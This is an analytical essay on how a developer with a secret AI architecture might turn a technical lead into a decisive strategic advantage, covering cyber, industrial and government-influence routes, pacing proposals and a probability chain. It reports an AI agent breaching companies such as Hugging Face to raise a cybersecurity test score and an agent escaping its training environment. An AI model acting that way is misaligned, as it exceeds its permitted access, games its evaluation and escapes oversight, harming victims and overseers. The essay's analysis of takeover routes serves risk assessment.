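Capturing a large share of the world economy is the most ordinary route to a decisive strategic advantage, and probably the slowest. World output is about $120 trillion a year. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would need five years to reach a tenth of that, even if it tripled its sales every year. It would need many chips to serve those customers, and any rival with a decent model would hold down its prices. It would also still have to pay taxes to governments, which could use military force against it.

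Cyber operations could start within days, since software is the only kind of weapon a model can make and deliver by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that an AI acting on its own breached several companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. But a break-in doesn't necessarily give the attacker control, and victims can recover even from sabotage. The Stuxnet worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them within months. A leader that used its best attacks would also show its victims what to repair. The leader might gain most from attacking rival AI companies, because delaying them by even a few months would add to its lead, but such attacks would be crimes and possibly acts of war.

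Weapons depend heavily on factories. The Manhattan Project employed over 100,000 people, and most of its budget went on plants to enrich uranium and produce plutonium rather than on designing the bomb. A superhuman AI designer could cut design time to almost nothing but would still have to wait for the plants to be built. It would also face countries that already have nuclear weapons, some on submarines that are hard to find.

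How long a leader needs to turn a technical lead into industrial dominance depends on how fast its factories can build more factories. Suppose a leader controls 0.1% of the world's industrial capacity and wants half of it. That takes about nine doublings, which is nine years if its factories double every year and nine weeks if they double every week. Yudkowsky expected the faster kind of growth, from machines that build things molecule by molecule. Bacteria copy themselves in under an hour, so growth that fast is physically possible. But nobody has made a general-purpose machine that does anything similar, and finding out how would take experiments as well as thought. A good part of the disagreement about decisive strategic advantage is about how short this doubling time could be.

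Of the ways to turn a technical lead into a decisive strategic advantage, gaining influence over a government requires the fewest new factories. A company has no army, and its offices, chips and staff are all inside some country's borders. But it could make itself indispensable to that country's intelligence services and armed forces, or help one faction against another, and so gain a say in how the state uses its existing power.

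Hernán Cortés had better weapons than the Aztecs, but he couldn't have conquered Mexico without local allies. People often cite the conquest as a case of a small group winning through technology. However, only about a thousand Spaniards took part in the final siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, alongside tens of thousands of soldiers from local peoples who hated Aztec rule. Smallpox had also killed many of the defenders before the siege.

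This route also leaves the most doubt about who would hold the advantage. A government that depends on a company's models has strong reasons to take control of the company, and may end up with the advantage itself.

### What governments and rivals would do in the meantime

Governments can act before a takeover happens. In the summer of 2026, the US government restricted several frontier models because of their capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. A few weeks is a large part of a lead that lasts only three or four months. However, stopping a company from selling a model doesn't necessarily stop its own researchers from using it, and a lead grows through internal use.

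A government can also inspect AI developers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that at the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Even so, an official who learned from an audit that one company was far ahead could act on it.

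The US government has forced a company to share its methods before. In 1956 it settled a competition case against AT&T, whose laboratory had invented the transistor, and the company had to license nearly 8,000 existing patents for free. A similar order would end an architectural lead, but the AT&T case took seven years to settle. Seizure is quicker but legally riskier. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. With new legislation, a government could go much further. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nearly all American nuclear technology under government control.

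Foreign governments have fewer legal powers over the leader than its own government does, and more reason to fear it. They could spy on it, cut off supplies it needs, sabotage its data centres or threaten war. They would be most likely to do so if they believed the lead was about to become permanent. The leader would therefore want to look weaker than it was, which is hard for a company that needs customers and investors.

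Rivals could shorten a lead by pooling their chips for one training run. In the earlier example of a tenfold gain and a ten-month lead, two equally large rivals that did this would cut the lead by about three months, and five would cut it by about seven. Competition law normally prevents such pooling, though a frightened government could allow it. Pooling could also help the leader. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a careful project that comes close to human-level AI first. If several companies did that, a small lead would become very large.

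### Would pacing shrink a lead or freeze it?

By late 2026 the leading developers were proposing limits on themselves. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan that Altman and Brockman published on 30 November. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and no developer would pass one without showing that its own safeguards were good enough. They didn't specify where the first threshold would be, who would check compliance or what the penalty for a breach would be. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. OpenAI says there was "a real competitive cost" to pausing the training of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment.

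On the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would include risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.

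The effect on a lead depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one company is five points ahead of another on the capability index and both normally gain 14 points a year.

| Limit | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4.3 |
| The leader alone stands still for six weeks | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Everyone slows to 7 points a year | 5 | 8.6 |
| Nobody may exceed the leader's current score | 0, after 4.3 months | 0 |

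A shared limit on the pace of progress keeps the capability gap the same but doubles the months the follower needs to close it. A shared cap on capability removes the gap, at least in public scores. OpenAI's plan is closer to a cap, since all developers would wait at each threshold until somebody showed it was safe to continue.

The leader may still keep a hidden advantage while it waits at the permitted limit. With a better architecture, it can reach that limit with less compute, use the saved compute to serve customers or run experiments, and be ready to move first when the limit rises. If regulators approve companies one at a time, the first to get approval could gain a new lead.

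The choice of measure also matters. According to 机器之心, OpenAI would use pretraining loss, but Kaplan objects that a company could easily make its loss look worse. Kaplan also expects a cap on pretraining to push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Such a cap would weaken a company whose secret was a better pretraining architecture and help one whose secret was in later training.

Anthropic's delay probably set it back much less than the second row of the table suggests, because its research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was moving on to later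 training anyway. The company certainly had other work to do, as its strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

A waiting period targets the feedback loop more directly. Anthropic says that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving AI capabilities. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits add up to 12 weeks. Lifland's estimates in the table assume that the wait applies to every improvement.

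| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are for overall progress. The effect on a lead could be larger, because Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier. Suppose a follower builds an equally good model three months after the leader. That model doesn't advance the frontier, so the follower can use it for research immediately. If the leader has to wait 60 days to use its own model this way, it will be the only one doing research with such a model for one month instead of three. A 90-day wait would eliminate that period. If the law made the follower wait just as long, the leader would keep the full three months.

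All of this assumes that everyone takes part. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them would be better off if they all slowed down, but each gains by racing while the others wait. In a letter signed in July, staff at several companies conceded that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable pacing that others can verify, rather than companies deciding for themselves when to slow down.

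China is the hardest case because an American limit would shrink the American lead over Chinese developers. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, so the United States would lose its lead if it did this alone and would probably need an agreement with China. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety and keep the export controls on chips. Together, these would slow both countries while preserving some of the American lead. Developers also influence each other without any agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's race to the front leads others to race too, and Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

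### The chain of conditions

For a secret architecture to end in world domination, five things have to happen:

1. One developer finds an architecture that gives a very large gain.
2. The secret lasts until the developer has made full use of it.
3. The developer has enough compute to make use of it.
4. The lead compounds, because the new models speed up the developer's research much more than its rivals can speed up theirs.
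5. The developer turns its lead into power before anyone stops it.

Suppose the chances are 15%, 35%, 70%, 15% and 4.8%. These numbers are made up to illustrate the calculation. Multiplied together, they give 0.026%, or about one in 3,800.

That calculation treats the five conditions as independent, but several depend on how quickly AI can improve itself. In a fast takeoff, the secret has to last only a few months, the lead is more likely to compound, and governments have less time to react. The table splits the same five averages between two scenarios, with a 10% chance of a fast takeoff.

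| Condition | Gradual takeoff (90%) | Fast takeoff (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large gain | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| Secret lasts long enough | 30% | 80% | 35% |
| Enough compute | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Lead compounds | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| Conversion into power | 2% | 30% | 4.8% |
| All five | 0.004% | 6% | 0.6% |

The chance of all five is now about 0.6%, or one in 164. That is 23 times the first answer, although the averages have not changed. Nearly all of that chance comes from the fast world, so the result depends mainly on how likely that world is. With Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, the result would be 2%, though he defined the term by economic growth and may not have had quite this world in mind. If a fast takeoff had a 1% chance, the result would be about 0.06%.

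Some of the links also make others less likely to hold. A larger gain gives spies, recruits and governments more reason to act, so it may be harder to keep secret and to use. If this halved both the chance of secrecy and the chance of conversion in the fast world, the total would fall from 0.6% to about 0.15%. Paying for compute also makes secrecy harder, because a developer that needs revenue to pay for its chips has to show customers what its models can do.

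The chain also covers only one way to get a decisive strategic advantage. A government could combine several companies' chips and staff, or a developer could get far ahead through spending alone, and neither would need a secret architecture.
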